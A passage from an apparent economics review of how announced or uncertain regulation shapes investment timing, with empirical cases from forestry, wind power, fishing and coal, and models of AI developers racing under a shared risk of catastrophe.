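Elections and treaty deadlines create the opposite uncertainty, because firms know when policy may change but not how. *Competition and the Bad News Principle in a Real Options Framework* (Nishide and Yagi, 2013) models two identical firms facing a known date on which the growth and volatility of demand will change, for better or worse. Investment costs 10 and the interest rate is 10%. A firm earns 1.5 times the level of demand while it is alone in the market and 1.0 times once its rival enters. The thresholds below are the ones the firms would use if each regime were permanent.

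| Regime | Growth | Volatility | Leader's threshold | Follower's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 0% | 70% | 2.01 | 4.21 |
| Good | 5% | 50% | 1.21 | 2.55 |
| Bad | −5% | 80% | 2.61 | 5.42 |

As the date approaches, the follower's threshold rises to 5.42 if the bad regime has any chance at all, just as if that regime were certain. The follower is risk-neutral, but with a day to go, waiting costs it only one day's profit and lets it find out whether it would be investing 10 in a shrinking market. The economist Ben Bernanke called this the bad news principle in 1983. Willingness to invest today depends on how bad the possible bad news is, and the possible good news does not matter.

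A leader that waits a day may lose more than a day's profit, because its rival may move first. Just before the date, its threshold is the level at which leading and following are worth the same on average over the two regimes. With the numbers in the table, this threshold is about 1.6 if the good regime has a 75% chance, 2.3 at 50%, and 2.6 at 25%. The threshold at even odds is above 1.9, the midpoint of 1.21 and 2.61, because the bad regime affects it more.

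So the leader invests early only if good news is likely and the lead is valuable. Nishide and Yagi reduce the value of the lead by raising what each firm earns in a shared market from 1.0 to as much as 1.4, close to the 1.5 a firm earns alone. The leader then holds back before the date much as the follower does, even with a 75% chance of good news.

As the date approaches, the two firms' thresholds can also move in opposite directions. With a 75% chance of good news and a current interest rate of 5%, the leader's threshold first rises and then falls, while the follower's first falls and then rises. Once the follower starts to hold back, the leader has less reason to hurry. Nearer the date, the likely good news matters more to the leader, and its threshold drops.

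Stokey (2013), in *Wait-and-See*, finds the same kind of pause in a model of taxation. A firm that expects a single tax change, but does not know what it will be, stops investing for a while and then carries out the postponed projects in a burst once the uncertainty ends.

The firms in these models wait because the news will affect a project whether or not they have already started it. An announced freeze that spares existing systems instead gives them an incentive to start before it takes effect.

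### Runs before an announced change

If firms know the date and content of an unfavourable rule, and the rule spares existing investments, many of them may invest just before it takes effect. Maoz and Ruble (2025), in *Competitive equilibrium, investment runs, and renewable energy subsidies*, study this behaviour in an industry of many small firms. In their model, the regulator raises the cost of entry once the industry reaches a certain size, as California did when it set its solar subsidy to fall at fixed levels of installed capacity. Firms enter gradually until the industry is somewhat below that size, then many enter at once and bring it to the threshold. Gradual entry then resumes at a slower pace.

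Firms may rush in for fear of missing the cheap entry, but Maoz and Ruble show that a run also occurs when the regulator raises the operating costs of every firm, including those already in the market. Higher costs will slow later entry, so firms already in the market will face fewer new competitors. This would give them unusually high profits, so more firms enter until the extra competition lowers the price enough to remove the gain.

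When the higher cost applies to everyone, the run still happens, but it is smaller and starts later. In the two-firm example above, a charge without an exemption caused no hurry at all. The results probably differ because the rules have different triggers. The charge in that example arrives at random, whatever the firms do. In Maoz and Ruble's model, the higher costs begin only when the industry grows past the critical size. That may happen long after the run, so the firms that took part pay the old costs for a while.

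They also find that:

- a larger rise in costs makes the run bigger and brings it forward. In the extreme case, where no further entry is possible, firms enter as soon as revenue covers cost, like rivals at 0.27 in the running example
- a more volatile market makes the run bigger but delays it
- uncertainty about the size of the rise, with the same average, makes the run smaller and delays it

The last result modestly supports unpredictability about how much a rule will cost, not about when it will arrive. On timing, Maoz and Ruble cite earlier work by Michele Moretto and Sergio Vergalli in which uncertainty about the level at which the regulator will cap an industry can also make a run smaller.

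### Replace the known date with a random one

Hagspiel, Kort and Wen compare announced and unannounced withdrawal of a subsidy. A single firm can build a green power plant whose cost per unit starts at 5 and falls by an uncertain amount each year. The government pays part of the cost and will withdraw the subsidy when the unit cost reaches 1.4. In one version, the government announces this threshold. In the other, the firm knows only that the subsidy may end at any time, with a hazard of 6.7% a year. The expected wait is 15 years in both versions, which makes the comparison fair.

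With an announcement, the firm often builds at the last moment, just before the cost reaches 1.4. In the numerical example, it does so for any subsidy between about 10% and 45% of the cost. Without a subsidy, it would wait until the cost fell to 0.76, which is also the best time for society, and then build a larger plant. Random timing removes the last-minute investment for subsidies up to about 30%, because the firm no longer knows which moment is the last and does not think the subsidy is worth building early for. Above 30%, random timing makes the firm build even earlier than an announcement would. The published version, *Green technology investment* (2025), concludes that making no announcement is better for society at intermediate levels of subsidy.

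The same trade-off appears in the running example. A lone firm's threshold stays at 0.40 if a freeze that exempts existing systems arrives at random, after ten years on average. If the regulator instead announces the same freeze for a date exactly ten years away, the firm's option is like a share option with an expiry date, and its threshold falls as the date approaches.

| Time until the announced freeze | Lone firm, announced freeze | Lone firm, random freeze |
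|---|---|---|
| 10 years | about 0.56 | 0.40 |
| 1 year | about 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Last moment | 0.27 | 0.40 |

The announced freeze does little harm for most of the ten years, then a lot near the end. Under the random freeze, the firm is always as impatient as it would be one year before an announced freeze.

This trade-off is worse with two rivals. Just before an announced freeze, the first firm deploys at any market level above 0.27. Under the random freeze, it deploys at any level above 0.28 from the first day. Making the date random therefore barely raises the final threshold, and from the start it exposes society to a rush almost as strong as the last-minute one. At a market level of 0.30, two rivals who expect a random freeze race at once, but they would wait if they expected no rule or one in the distant future.

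A random freeze holds back the second system more than an announced one does. On the last day before an announced freeze, the follower has to enter or give up for good, so it enters at any level above 0.76, where a shared market covers its cost. Under a random freeze, it waits until the level reaches 1.14. A regulator who worries mainly about several companies deploying in the same week might therefore prefer an uncertain date, even though the first deployment would come sooner.

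If a shutdown exempts no firm, there is no last-minute rush to deploy, so random timing can't reduce one. When the regulator announces the shutdown ten years ahead, a lone firm needs a market level of at least 1.14 to recover its cost. With one year left it needs about 10, so deployment largely stops well before the date. Under a random shutdown the break-even level stays at 1.27, which is slightly higher than with ten years' notice and far lower than with one year left.

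Keeping the date secret thus matters mainly for rules with an exemption, and even then random timing helps only in fairly narrow circumstances. It works best when the reward for beating the rule is too small for firms to chase without a deadline. It also works when the market is still so far below even the lowered threshold that no firm can profitably hurry yet. When firms are close to deploying and an early lead is valuable, a regulator does better to remove the exemption than to hide the date.

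## Check how firms behaved when they expected a rule

Landowners, fishing fleets and power companies have all had to decide whether to act while a rule was possible but not certain. Most hurried when acting early let them avoid the rule and waited when it didn't, which is roughly what the models of random timing predict. There is much less evidence on rivalry, because few of them were competing to act first. Nobody can observe the threshold each would have chosen without the prospect of a rule, so in this section hurrying means acting sooner than similar owners or firms that had less to fear from the rule.

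### Landowners who cut their trees before a bird arrived

The US Endangered Species Act forbids landowners to damage habitat that an endangered species occupies, but they may clear suitable habitat that is still empty. In North Carolina, the arrival of a red-cockaded woodpecker was therefore much like a regulatory freeze that comes at a random time and doesn't apply to earlier actions. The bird nests in old pines and may travel up to 15 miles to find new ones, so a forest owner can't tell when one will arrive and logging will have to stop. Federal guidelines from 1985 required owners to protect 60 to 300 acres for each colony. Estimates of the timber income lost on 200 acres ranged from $30,000 to $200,000.

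Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, reduce the owner's decision to one condition. Cutting early pays if

chance of restriction × income lost if restricted > cost of cutting early.

An owner with a 5% chance of losing $100,000 should therefore cut early if doing so costs less than $5,000. The chance of restriction depends partly on how likely officials are to notice the birds, so better detection should lead to more early cutting.

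To test this, Lueck and Michael compared 1,199 private forest plots that the US Forest Service surveyed in 1984–85 and again in 1989–90. They measured the risk of restriction by the number of known colonies nearby. A 50-year-old stand with no colonies within 15 miles had a 44.1% chance of harvest between the surveys, compared with 50.9% for a stand with 171 colonies. Owners in areas with the most birds also cut their trees 2.5 to 3.3 years younger than owners in areas with few birds. Lueck and Michael suspect that a small number of owners changed their plans a lot. If one owner in ten cut at 40 years instead of 70, the average harvest age would fall by three years.

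The main weakness is that the study compares places, so any other difference between areas near woodpeckers and the rest of the region could explain part of the result. The statistical results are also fragile. Colonies within 5 miles of a plot, where the threat of restriction should be greatest, had no significant effect, perhaps because some plots that close were already restricted. The results on harvest age are significant at the usual 5% level only in a one-tailed test, which looks for an effect only in the predicted direction.

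Other studies of the same bird have mixed results. Zhang (2004), in *Endangered Species and Timber Harvesting*, used different data and also found that owners near known or suspected habitat were more likely to cut, and to clear-cut. But Michael (1998), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction and the Endangered Species Act*, found that only industrial owners responded. This is the opposite of what Lueck and Michael's model suggests, since smaller and less wealthy owners are probably more averse to risk and so have more reason to cut early.

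In a follow-up, Lueck and Michael (2004) found little sign of early cutting in data from the 1990s. Owners had less to fear by then, because a draft government manual of 1992 roughly halved the acreage required for each colony, and from 1995 owners who agreed to protect a base population could avoid any further restrictions. The disappearance of the effect therefore fits the model, but it also fits the possibility that the 1980s result was partly luck.

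Owners of building land seem to have reacted similarly. The economists John List, Michael Margolis and Daniel Osgood studied land near Tucson, Arizona, that the government had marked as critical habitat for the cactus ferruginous pygmy owl. Adler, in *Anti-Conservation Incentives* (2008), reports that this land was developed a year earlier, on average, than equivalent parcels outside the marked area. The government published its proposals months before any restrictions, so owners had time to act. Adler is a law professor and a critic of the Act, and his article gathers studies that support his criticism. A more basic weakness is that officials don't choose habitat at random. If the marked land lay just beyond the edge of the growing city, developers may have been about to build there anyway.

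A case from North Carolina is less open to that objection. In 2006 the government published a map of woodpecker clusters in one small town. Over eight months the town issued 368 logging permits but, as Adler notes, few building permits. Owners who clear their land and build nothing on it are probably trying to escape a rule. However, the evidence comes from only one town and has no comparison group.

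### Wind farms and a tax credit that kept expiring

Wind developers in the United States knew the date their main subsidy was due to expire but not whether Congress would renew it. The subsidy was a tax credit for each unit of electricity a farm produced in its first ten years. Until the end of 2012, a farm qualified only if it was running before the current law expired, and it then kept the credit whatever Congress did next. Chen (2024), in *The Dynamic Efficiency of Policy Uncertainty*, found that ten times as many farms opened in December 2012 as in an average month since 2001. Congress renewed the credit two days after it lapsed and made the renewal retroactive.

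Using a model of developers' decisions, Chen estimated that in 2011 they saw only about a 30% chance of renewal. If they had been sure of renewal, they would have launched 52.7% fewer projects that year, and the postponed projects would have started 3.56 years later on average. The total number of projects over 11 years would hardly have changed. Developers who hurried built with worse turbines, because the technology was improving quickly. In their first year, farms built from 2008 to 2013 produced 32% of what they could have produced at continuous full power, compared with 41% for farms built from 2014 to 2018.

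Most of that cost came from the expected loss from possible non-renewal rather than from unpredictability. A guaranteed renewal is worth more than a 30% chance of one, so it removes that expected loss along with the uncertainty. Chen separated the two by simulating developers who faced the same average chance of renewal but learned the outcome before deciding whether to build. They rushed less, but this recovered only 14% of the gain to society from guaranteed renewal, and removing the expected loss accounted for the rest.

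Chen infers the 30% figure from investment patterns rather than a survey, assuming that investment would otherwise have followed a smooth path and attributing departures from it to developers' beliefs. In 2012, developers could choose a federal grant for 30% of their investment costs instead of the tax credit, and that grant was certain to end after that year. Chen treats the two subsidies as equivalent, but some of the December rush may have been a response to the grant's deadline.

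A deadline known in advance can also produce a rush. US wind developers who began construction before 4 July 2026 can collect their tax credits if they finish by the end of 2030. Those who missed that date must finish by the end of 2027. Wood Mackenzie's *US wind growth is becoming a race against the clock* reports that firm turbine orders in the first quarter of 2026 were more than five times those of a year earlier, although construction starts rose only 8%. These are a consultancy's market figures, with no comparison group.

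### A fishing ground that several fleets shared

Unlike the landowners, who each had their own trees, fishing fleets compete for the same catch, so they come closer to a race. On 1 January 2015, the Pacific nation of Kiribati closed the Phoenix Islands Protected Area, an area of ocean about the size of California, to commercial fishing. McDermott, Meng and colleagues (2019), in *The blue paradox*, used satellite records to compare fishing there with fishing around Kiribati's other islands, 500 to 1,000 kilometres away.

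Fishing followed nearly the same course in both areas until August 2013. The earliest mention of a full closure found in a web search dates from that September. Fishing in the future reserve then rose above that in the comparison area, by 130% over the period before the closure. The extra fishing cancelled out the first year and a half of the ban. This evidence comes from a single reserve, and McDermott and colleagues could not observe what the captains expected.

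The researchers were surprised to find a rush. If any fleet can enter a fishery, competition should already have used up the profit, so an expected closure would give fleets no reason to hurry. Their suggested explanations include limits on who could fish and fleets' knowledge of particular waters, which may have given some fleets a partial claim to the fish. Fleets increased their fishing roughly in proportion to how much they had fished there before, so the rush did not come mostly from newcomers.

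The same puzzle appears in milder form in the running example, where a random freeze that spares existing systems lowers the first rival's threshold less than it lowers a lone firm's. This is because competition has already removed most of the value of waiting. Yet competitors in the fishery still rushed before a ban, perhaps because their competition was incomplete.

### Elections and lawsuits that made firms wait

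*Political Uncertainty and Corporate Investment Cycles* (Julio and Yook, 2012) compared company investment in election years and other years around the world. Investment was 4.8% lower in election years, after allowing for firms' growth opportunities and economic conditions. Julio told London Business School that the study used elections because election timing has nothing to do with the economy. That is less true where a government can call an early election. Candace Jens avoided most of this problem by studying elections for US state governors, who serve fixed terms. According to Tulane University, she found that firms cut capital spending by about 5% before these elections.

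A new government's taxes and regulations usually apply to old projects as well as new ones, so investing before the vote gives little protection. The pause therefore fits the models in which firms wait for news. Nishide and Yagi also describe it as consistent with their model of two rivals and a known date. But an average over all firms can't test their more interesting prediction, that a firm with a valuable lead to win may not wait. The average also covers all kinds of investment, so it doesn't show how firms respond to the prospect of a particular rule.

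In 2005 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced tighter limits on sulphur dioxide from coal plants in the eastern states. Florida, Minnesota and Texas argued in court that they should be excluded, and their plants did not get an answer until December 2008. *Waiting on the Courts* (Dorsey 2017) found that these plants installed fewer scrubbers, which are expensive to build and impossible to resell, and relied more on buying permits or cleaner coal. After the court ruled that Florida and Texas must comply, plants there became more likely than others to install scrubbers. Dorsey estimates that the delay cost $252 million.

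Average emission rates fell by 23% between 2004 and 2009 in the states that were sure to be covered and by 11% in the three that had sued. This comparison is too simple, because the plants in those three states were cleaner to begin with and 40% of them already had scrubbers, against 15% elsewhere. Dorsey allows for these differences and shows that the two groups had responded alike to an earlier rule. The remaining weakness is that the lawsuit made regulation less likely as well as less certain. A plant owner with only an even chance of needing a scrubber has less reason to buy one, whatever the value of waiting.

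A newer study, *Policy Uncertainty in the Market for Coal Electricity* (Gowrisankaran, Langer and Zhang, 2024; published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2025), holds the average chance of enforcement constant. It examines a later rule on mercury and other toxic emissions, which the agency completed in 2012 for enforcement by 2016 and opponents took to the Supreme Court. Generators could install equipment or close, and both choices were expensive to reverse. Gowrisankaran and colleagues compared them with generators in states with their own mercury rules, which hardly anyone expected the courts to overturn. From the differences in behaviour, they inferred that generators' perceived chance of enforcement fell from 100% in 2012 to 43% in 2014, then recovered, averaging about 80%.

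They then simulated what would have happened if generators had faced the same 80% chance but learned the outcome in 2012. Fewer plants would have closed, so the uncertainty led to more irreversible closures. Profits would have been $1.39 billion higher, and the extra pollution from plants staying open would have caused between $0.65 billion and $1.78 billion in damage.

In the paper's example of how uncertainty can do this, a generator must decide whether to close before it knows if a court will uphold a rule requiring $200 million of equipment. The court is equally likely to uphold the rule or strike it down, so the expected cost of staying open is $100 million.

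| Profit without the rule | Decision before the ruling | Decision after the ruling |
|---|---|---|
| $150 million | Stays open | Closes half the time |
| $50 million | Closes | Closes half the time |

Many real generators resembled the weaker plant in the example, because cheap natural gas had cut their profits. Neither plant in the example can wait for the ruling, so the value of waiting does not affect the result.

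The inferred beliefs depend on how well generators in the two groups of states match. The state rules were weaker. Gowrisankaran and colleagues allow compliance costs to differ, but any other unexplained difference would end up in the estimate of confidence. The effect on closures is also simulated.

The two coal studies show why delaying an irreversible act isn't always safer. A plant keeps polluting while it waits to install a scrubber, but stops if it closes early. A regulator who wants to slow a hazardous deployment needs uncertainty to delay the deployment itself. Uncertainty that delays only the purchase of safety equipment may do harm.

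### Sort the cases by exemption, rivals and date

| Case | Did acting early escape the rule? | Could a rival take the opportunity? | Was the date known? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woodpecker forests | Yes | No | No | Owners cut earlier |
| Land near Tucson | Largely | No | Roughly | Owners built about a year earlier |
| Wind tax credit, 2012 | Yes, farms kept the credit | Partly | Yes, but renewal was in doubt | Developers rushed to open by December |
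| Pacific fishing ground | Yes, fleets kept their catch | Yes, to a degree | Not at first | Fishing more than doubled |
| National elections | Usually not | Varied | Usually | Firms invested less |
| Sulphur rule in court | No | No | Start date known, coverage in doubt | Plants put off scrubbers |
| Mercury rule in court | No | Closing helped rivals | Yes, but enforcement was in doubt | More plants closed |

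The cases divide most clearly by whether acting early exempted people from the rule. People hurried in all four cases where it did, and firms held back in two of the three where it did not. The exception is the mercury rule, which differs from the models because a deadline forced generators to choose before they knew the outcome.

A known date seems to affect the form of a rush more than whether one happens. Wind developers crowded into the final month, while forest owners, who had no date to aim for, cut somewhat younger trees year after year. The announced and random freezes in the running example differed in the same way. Wind power and forestry are too different to tell whether a known or an unknown date caused more rushing.

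The studies in the table can't show whether competition strengthens the response, because none compares the same rule with and without a rival. Wind developers competed mildly to be first, since the first to sell to a utility met the largest share of that utility's unfilled need for renewable power. Coal generators had reason to stay open longer than their rivals, since each one that closed left more profit for the rest.

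These cases also don't resemble two firms that could ruin each other. A landowner who fells a forest too early doesn't endanger the forest next door, and a badly timed wind farm loses money mainly for its owner and the taxpayer. The studies also give a poor idea of how often people hurry, because a sudden wave of clear-cutting attracts more researchers and critics than an uneventful decade does.

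### Measuring a response that starts before the rule

A common way to evaluate a policy is to compare changes in places that adopted it with changes in places that didn't, starting from the last period before it took effect. If people have already responded by then, the starting point is wrong. *Omitted Variable Bias in Difference-in-Differences Designs* (2026) uses data on US minimum wages to show how much this can matter. The estimated fall in teenage employment in 2007 is 3.66% assuming employers responded only once the increase took effect, and 7.4% allowing for a response a year early. The larger figure is right only if no other cause explains why employment was already changing, and the paper tests how strong such a cause would have to be.

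Evaluators also need to decide which event they are evaluating. *Refining the Notion of No Anticipation in Difference-in-Differences Studies* (2025) gives a hypothetical example in which a government learns that some cars are defective, makes this public and seizes them two days later. The decision to seize the cars prevents accidents, but the seizure doesn't, because people have already reacted to the news. When a rule exempts earlier action, the decision to adopt it can cause harm that enforcement then appears to fix. Someone who judged the Pacific reserve by comparing 2015 with 2014 would credit the ban with ending a surge in fishing that the prospect of the ban had caused.

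## Add a disaster that would harm both firms

A company that deploys an unsafe AI system might ruin its rival along with itself. In the simplest model, a disaster that harms both firms, whichever of them caused it, doesn't make them more careful, because a firm that waits is just as exposed to its rival's mistake. Costs that fall only on the firm that deploys do slow the race, and in some models so does the chance to see a rival hold back. In this section, rushing means deploying at a lower threshold than would be best for the two firms combined. Harm to anyone else would raise that benchmark further.

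### Why the size of the disaster drops out

Tan compares the two positions at the moment of deployment. Let V be the value of the technology, I the cost of deploying it, s the follower's share of the market and π the probability that the technology is safe. If it is unsafe, each firm loses D. Then

L = (1 − s)πV − (1 − π)D − I,

F = sπV − (1 − π)D.

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)D, appears in both lines, so it vanishes when a firm compares leading with following. The two are equally good at the preemption threshold,

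V = I / ((1 − 2s)π).

Two other thresholds do depend on D. The leader breaks even at the survival threshold, where L = 0:

V = (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − s)π).

The two firms together break even at the social threshold, where L + F = 0:

V = (I + 2(1 − π)D) / π.

The 2 counts the rival's loss as well as the leader's own. The table shows the formulas' results for a cost of 10, a safety probability of 0.8 and a follower's share of 0.1.

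| Loss to each firm in a disaster | Preemption threshold | Survival threshold | Social threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.6 | 13.9 | 12.5 |
| 100 | 15.6 | 41.7 | 62.5 |
| 1,000 | 15.6 | 291.7 | 512.5 |

With a disaster loss D of 100, a firm that fears its rival deploys at any point between 15.6 and 41.7, even though it expects to lose by doing so. Tan calls this range the "suicide region" and shows that it widens as the disaster gets worse. The conclusion is right, but Proposition 3 of the paper has a sign error. It defines the region's width as the preemption threshold minus the survival threshold, which is negative here and falls as D rises. The correct width is the survival threshold minus the preemption threshold, which grows by (1 − π)/((1 − s)π), or about 0.28, for each unit of D.

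The cancellation is exact only if both firms are equally safe. If a firm believes its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 75%, following exposes it to more danger than leading, and its threshold for deploying drops from 15.6 to about 7.8. If it puts the rival's chance at 70%, it will deploy whatever the technology is worth. When a firm thinks it is safer than its rival, the prospect of a worse disaster makes it hurry, and the firms most worried about safety may hurry most. A firm would hold back only if it thought itself less safe than its rival, and few developers describe themselves that way.

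The argument has a gap, because at 15.6 leading and following are each worth −18.75, while both firms would have zero if neither deployed. A firm would accept −18.75 only if it expected its rival to deploy. Tan assumes that it expects this, treating the rival's acceleration as the default in a race already under way. A 2025 RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which Tan's paper discusses, starts its analysis before the race and finds that mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first.

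The thresholds also leave out the value of waiting. They mark where a payoff reaches zero or where two payoffs are equal, as if the choice were now or never. Tan leaves the option's valuation to later work. The thresholds also hold π fixed, although in the model π rises with time spent on safety research.

### The same disaster in the running example

The running example includes the value of waiting. Suppose the first deployment exposes each firm to an expected loss of 20, the same as a 20% chance of losing 100, and the second deployment adds no further danger. The values of leading and following both fall by 20 and still cross at 0.37. A lone firm would treat the loss as an extra cost and wait until 1.93 instead of 0.64. Two firms acting as one would count both losses and wait until 3.21. So the loss still cancels out when a firm compares leading with following, and the race is now much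 further from the best date.

But the disaster also makes a second outcome possible. Without it, an agreement to wait and deploy together breaks down because leading alone is worth more than keeping the agreement. Before the follower is ready to enter, leading alone is worth at most about 14.5, so an expected loss of 20 from the disaster makes it unprofitable. If each firm expects the other to wait, both will wait until the market reaches 5.5 and then deploy together. When the market is at 0.37, this plan is worth about 0.4 to each firm, compared with −19.1 in the race.

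Joint waiting becomes self-enforcing once the expected loss to each firm exceeds about 9. The size of the disaster therefore determines whether two rational firms have any alternative to racing, though it doesn't change the racing threshold.

In Tan's market this second outcome is much harder to sustain. The leader permanently keeps 90% of the market, so the value of leading rises without limit as the market grows. Once the market exceeds 41.7, a firm does better by leading even if its rival would have waited. Both firms can foresee this, so each has a reason to act a little before the other. How far a shared disaster can restrain two firms therefore depends on whether the loser can still catch up.

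The difference matters for what people in AI call a warning shot, a limited accident that shows everyone how bad a larger one could be. Tan predicts that such an accident won't slow the race unless it leads governments to change the payoffs. In the running example, it could slow the race if it convinced each firm that the expected loss was above 9 and that its rival now thought so too.

### Charge the deployer, or share the prize

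A penalty that only the deploying firm pays doesn't cancel. If an unsafe deployment costs the leader a further P, Tan's preemption threshold becomes

V = (I + (1 − π)P) / ((1 − 2s)π).

The system is unsafe one time in five, so a penalty of 50 has an expected cost of 10, which raises the threshold from 15.6 to 31.3. An expected cost of 50 would raise it to 93.8. These figures assume risk-neutral firms, and a cautious or reckless firm would respond differently to a rare penalty.

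The penalty must be 150 to reach the social threshold of 62.5. Tan's general rule sets the penalty at twice each firm's loss from a disaster, which is 200 here, but it assumes that the follower gets nothing. No company could pay twice the cost of a global catastrophe, and a severe enough one would leave nobody to collect the penalty. Tan therefore wants firms to put up capital beforehand, through an escrow account or a catastrophe bond, and to forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate, even if no harm follows.

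The deposit differs from the penalty in the formula, which the firm pays only if its system proves unsafe. A firm that deploys without certification is certain to forfeit its deposit, so it counts the whole sum. A deposit of 30 would therefore hold back an uncertified deployment as effectively as a penalty of 150 for an unsafe one. That makes the proposal more practical than Tan suggests. But a certified firm forfeits nothing, so the proposal's effect on it depends entirely on how demanding the certifier is.

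Suppose the first deployment might provoke a regulatory crackdown that would make the leader and the follower lose the same amount. The expected loss cancels out, as it does for the disaster, no matter how severe or unpredictable the crackdown is. The random shutdown in the running example raised the threshold because it took more from a firm with a deployed product than from one without. To slow a race, a regulator has to make the leader worse off relative to the follower.

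Sharing the prize instead makes second place more attractive. One proposal is a windfall clause, an agreement to distribute exceptionally large profits from AI. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) examines it in a 2016 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, where safety work slows a firm down, the fastest firm wins, and a disaster destroys all the value. Each firm cuts safety to improve its chance of winning, which pushes its rivals to do the same.

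In Tan's model the preemption threshold reaches the social one when the follower's share is

s = (1 − π)D / (I + 2(1 − π)D) = 20/50 = 0.4.

The result is sensitive to the share. At 0.3 the threshold is only 31.3, the same as with a penalty of 50. At 0.45 it is 125, and at 0.5 neither firm would ever want to lead. Tan regards an overshoot as a useful safety margin, since delay only postpones benefits. That argument is easier to accept for a share of 0.45 than for one that keeps a valuable technology off the market for ever.

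### How much of the hurry comes from the prize

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to quantify a race between three AI developers, each choosing how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. The race runs from the first AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field, and a catastrophe caused by any developer ends the prospects of all three. In this model, the shared harm only partly cancels out of each developer's decision. Every developer's research adds to the danger, so one that slows down makes itself slightly safer, but it ignores the two thirds of the benefit that go to its rivals.

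Gan measures the pressure by a hurdle, the reduction in danger that would persuade a developer to delay one more month. If a common rule set the pace for all three developers, the hurdle would be 0.25% a month, which is the discount rate. A developer that counts only a third of the benefit requires three times as much, or 0.75%. The chance of beating its rivals to the prize adds 7.5 percentage points, for a total of about 8.3%. The three developers finish in 18 months with a 75% probability of catastrophe when they race, compared with 69 months and 6% under the common rule.

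These figures describe a scenario, and the 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan sets the strength of the competition so that racing developers spend half their computing power on research, and the prize's large role follows mostly from that choice. Its role also depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the competition for the prize closes 91% of the gap between 75% and 6% if it comes first, but only 39% if developers already count the whole danger from their own research. With a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, those shares are 69% and 20%.

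Still, Gan's model corrects one point in Tan's by showing that waiting does some good even if nobody else waits. If one developer cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the other two reduce theirs from 50% to 35% of their computing power, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. This drop in probability is about a quarter of what the common rule would achieve.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. The firms may race towards a technology with a negative expected value, as Tan also finds, but here they do so only when the market exceeds a critical size. Below that size, reaching the technology has a positive expected value for the firms. Giving every firm more resources always brings the technology sooner, but whether it makes the outcome more or less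 dangerous depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that when a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, the firms shift resources from safety to speed. Gan finds a similar result in a model where each additional developer brings its own computing power. In that model, the probability of catastrophe is 53% with two developers, 75% with three and 81% with four or five.

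### Firms that see each other stop

In all these models, each firm commits to a course of action and can't respond to what its rival does. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh let the firms observe and respond to each other. Two firms advance their technology at the same speed until they choose to stop, and a firm that has stopped can't start again. Each firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. While either firm is still developing, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits, and the hazard rate depends on how advanced the leading technology is. Once both have stopped, the danger ends and they keep their current profits.

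A firm level with its rival can then ask what it would gain by going slightly further if the rival stood still. It should stop once

proportional growth in its profit ≤ hazard rate.

Fudenberg and Koh prove that no equilibrium takes the technology beyond the first point where this holds. Suppose both firms have reached that point and one stops. The other sees this and stops too, because with its rival standing still, the danger of going on outweighs the gain. Each firm knows the other would respond this way, so either can end the race by stopping. The technology also always gets at least as far as a firm would take it if its rival had never begun.

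In one example, a firm's profit grows by 30% per unit of technology from its own progress and by a further 50% from the customers it takes from a rival at the same level. The hazard rate starts at 20% and rises exponentially. It reaches 80% at a technology level of about 3.5, so the race ends by that level, though it can't end before about 1.9. Doubling the hazard rate throughout would lower the upper limit to about 1.7, so greater danger does restrain the firms in this model.

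Fudenberg and Koh's result differs from Tan's because a firm that stops in their model gives its rival a reason to stop too, which removes the danger. Tan's follower can't avoid the disaster by holding back, since it has no influence on whether the leader deploys.

Their upper limit therefore depends on the danger ending when development does. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a technology that stays dangerous after everyone has stopped. A firm then faces the existing danger whatever it does, so only the additional danger from further development can deter it. With the numbers above, that additional danger is never large enough, and the upper limit disappears. The limit also disappears if a firm can resume development, although the threat to resume might help sustain an early agreement.

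### When news is slow and trust is low

News that one firm has stopped may take time to reach the other. Fudenberg and Koh assume that it arrives at random, at a constant rate, and study a case where both firms would choose to stop at once if each could see the other do so. A firm's own progress raises its profit by 50% a year, its rival's progress lowers it by 25%, the hazard rate of the disaster is 1 a year while either firm continues, and the discount rate is 10%. (The paper doesn't name the unit of time, but years fit the discount rate.) Slow news alone does little harm in this case, because if each firm is sure that the other is rational, racing until the disaster becomes an equilibrium only when news takes more than 15 years to arrive on average.

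Distrust does far more. Suppose each firm thinks that its rival may be of a kind that never stops, whatever happens. When news takes two years on average, the formulas divide trust into three zones:

- If a firm gives its rival less than about a 9% chance of being willing to stop, every equilibrium is a race until the disaster.
- Between 9% and 17%, the firms may either stop together at once or race for ever, depending on what each expects.
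- Above 17%, a firm is willing to stop first if its rival seems likely enough to hold out. Two rational firms may still race for ever, but the chance of it has an upper limit that falls quickly as trust rises.

Faster news moves the two boundaries in opposite directions. Firms that plan to stop on the same day are tempted to keep going until they have confirmed that the other really stopped. Waiting is dangerous if confirmation takes years, but if it takes months, the danger is small enough that both firms wait and neither stops. A firm thinking of stopping first needs the news to travel fast, because it falls behind and remains in danger until its rival finds out. Speeding up the news can therefore rule out stopping together before it makes stopping first worthwhile. The next table shows this for two firms that each give the other about an 8% chance of being willing to stop.

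| Average time until a rival learns of a stop | What rational firms do |
|---|---|
| More than 2.3 years | Stop together at once, or race for ever |
| Between about 7 months and 2.3 years | Race for ever |
| Less than about 7 months | May stop, because one is willing to go first |

The recovery in the last row is gradual. Even if news were instantaneous, the only guarantee at this level of trust is that two rational firms race for ever at most 30% of the time. The harmful middle range occurs only when trust is very low, which in this example means that each firm gives the other between roughly a 7% and a 12% chance of being willing to stop. Above about 12%, faster news never makes things worse.

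### Slowing down, and hiding progress

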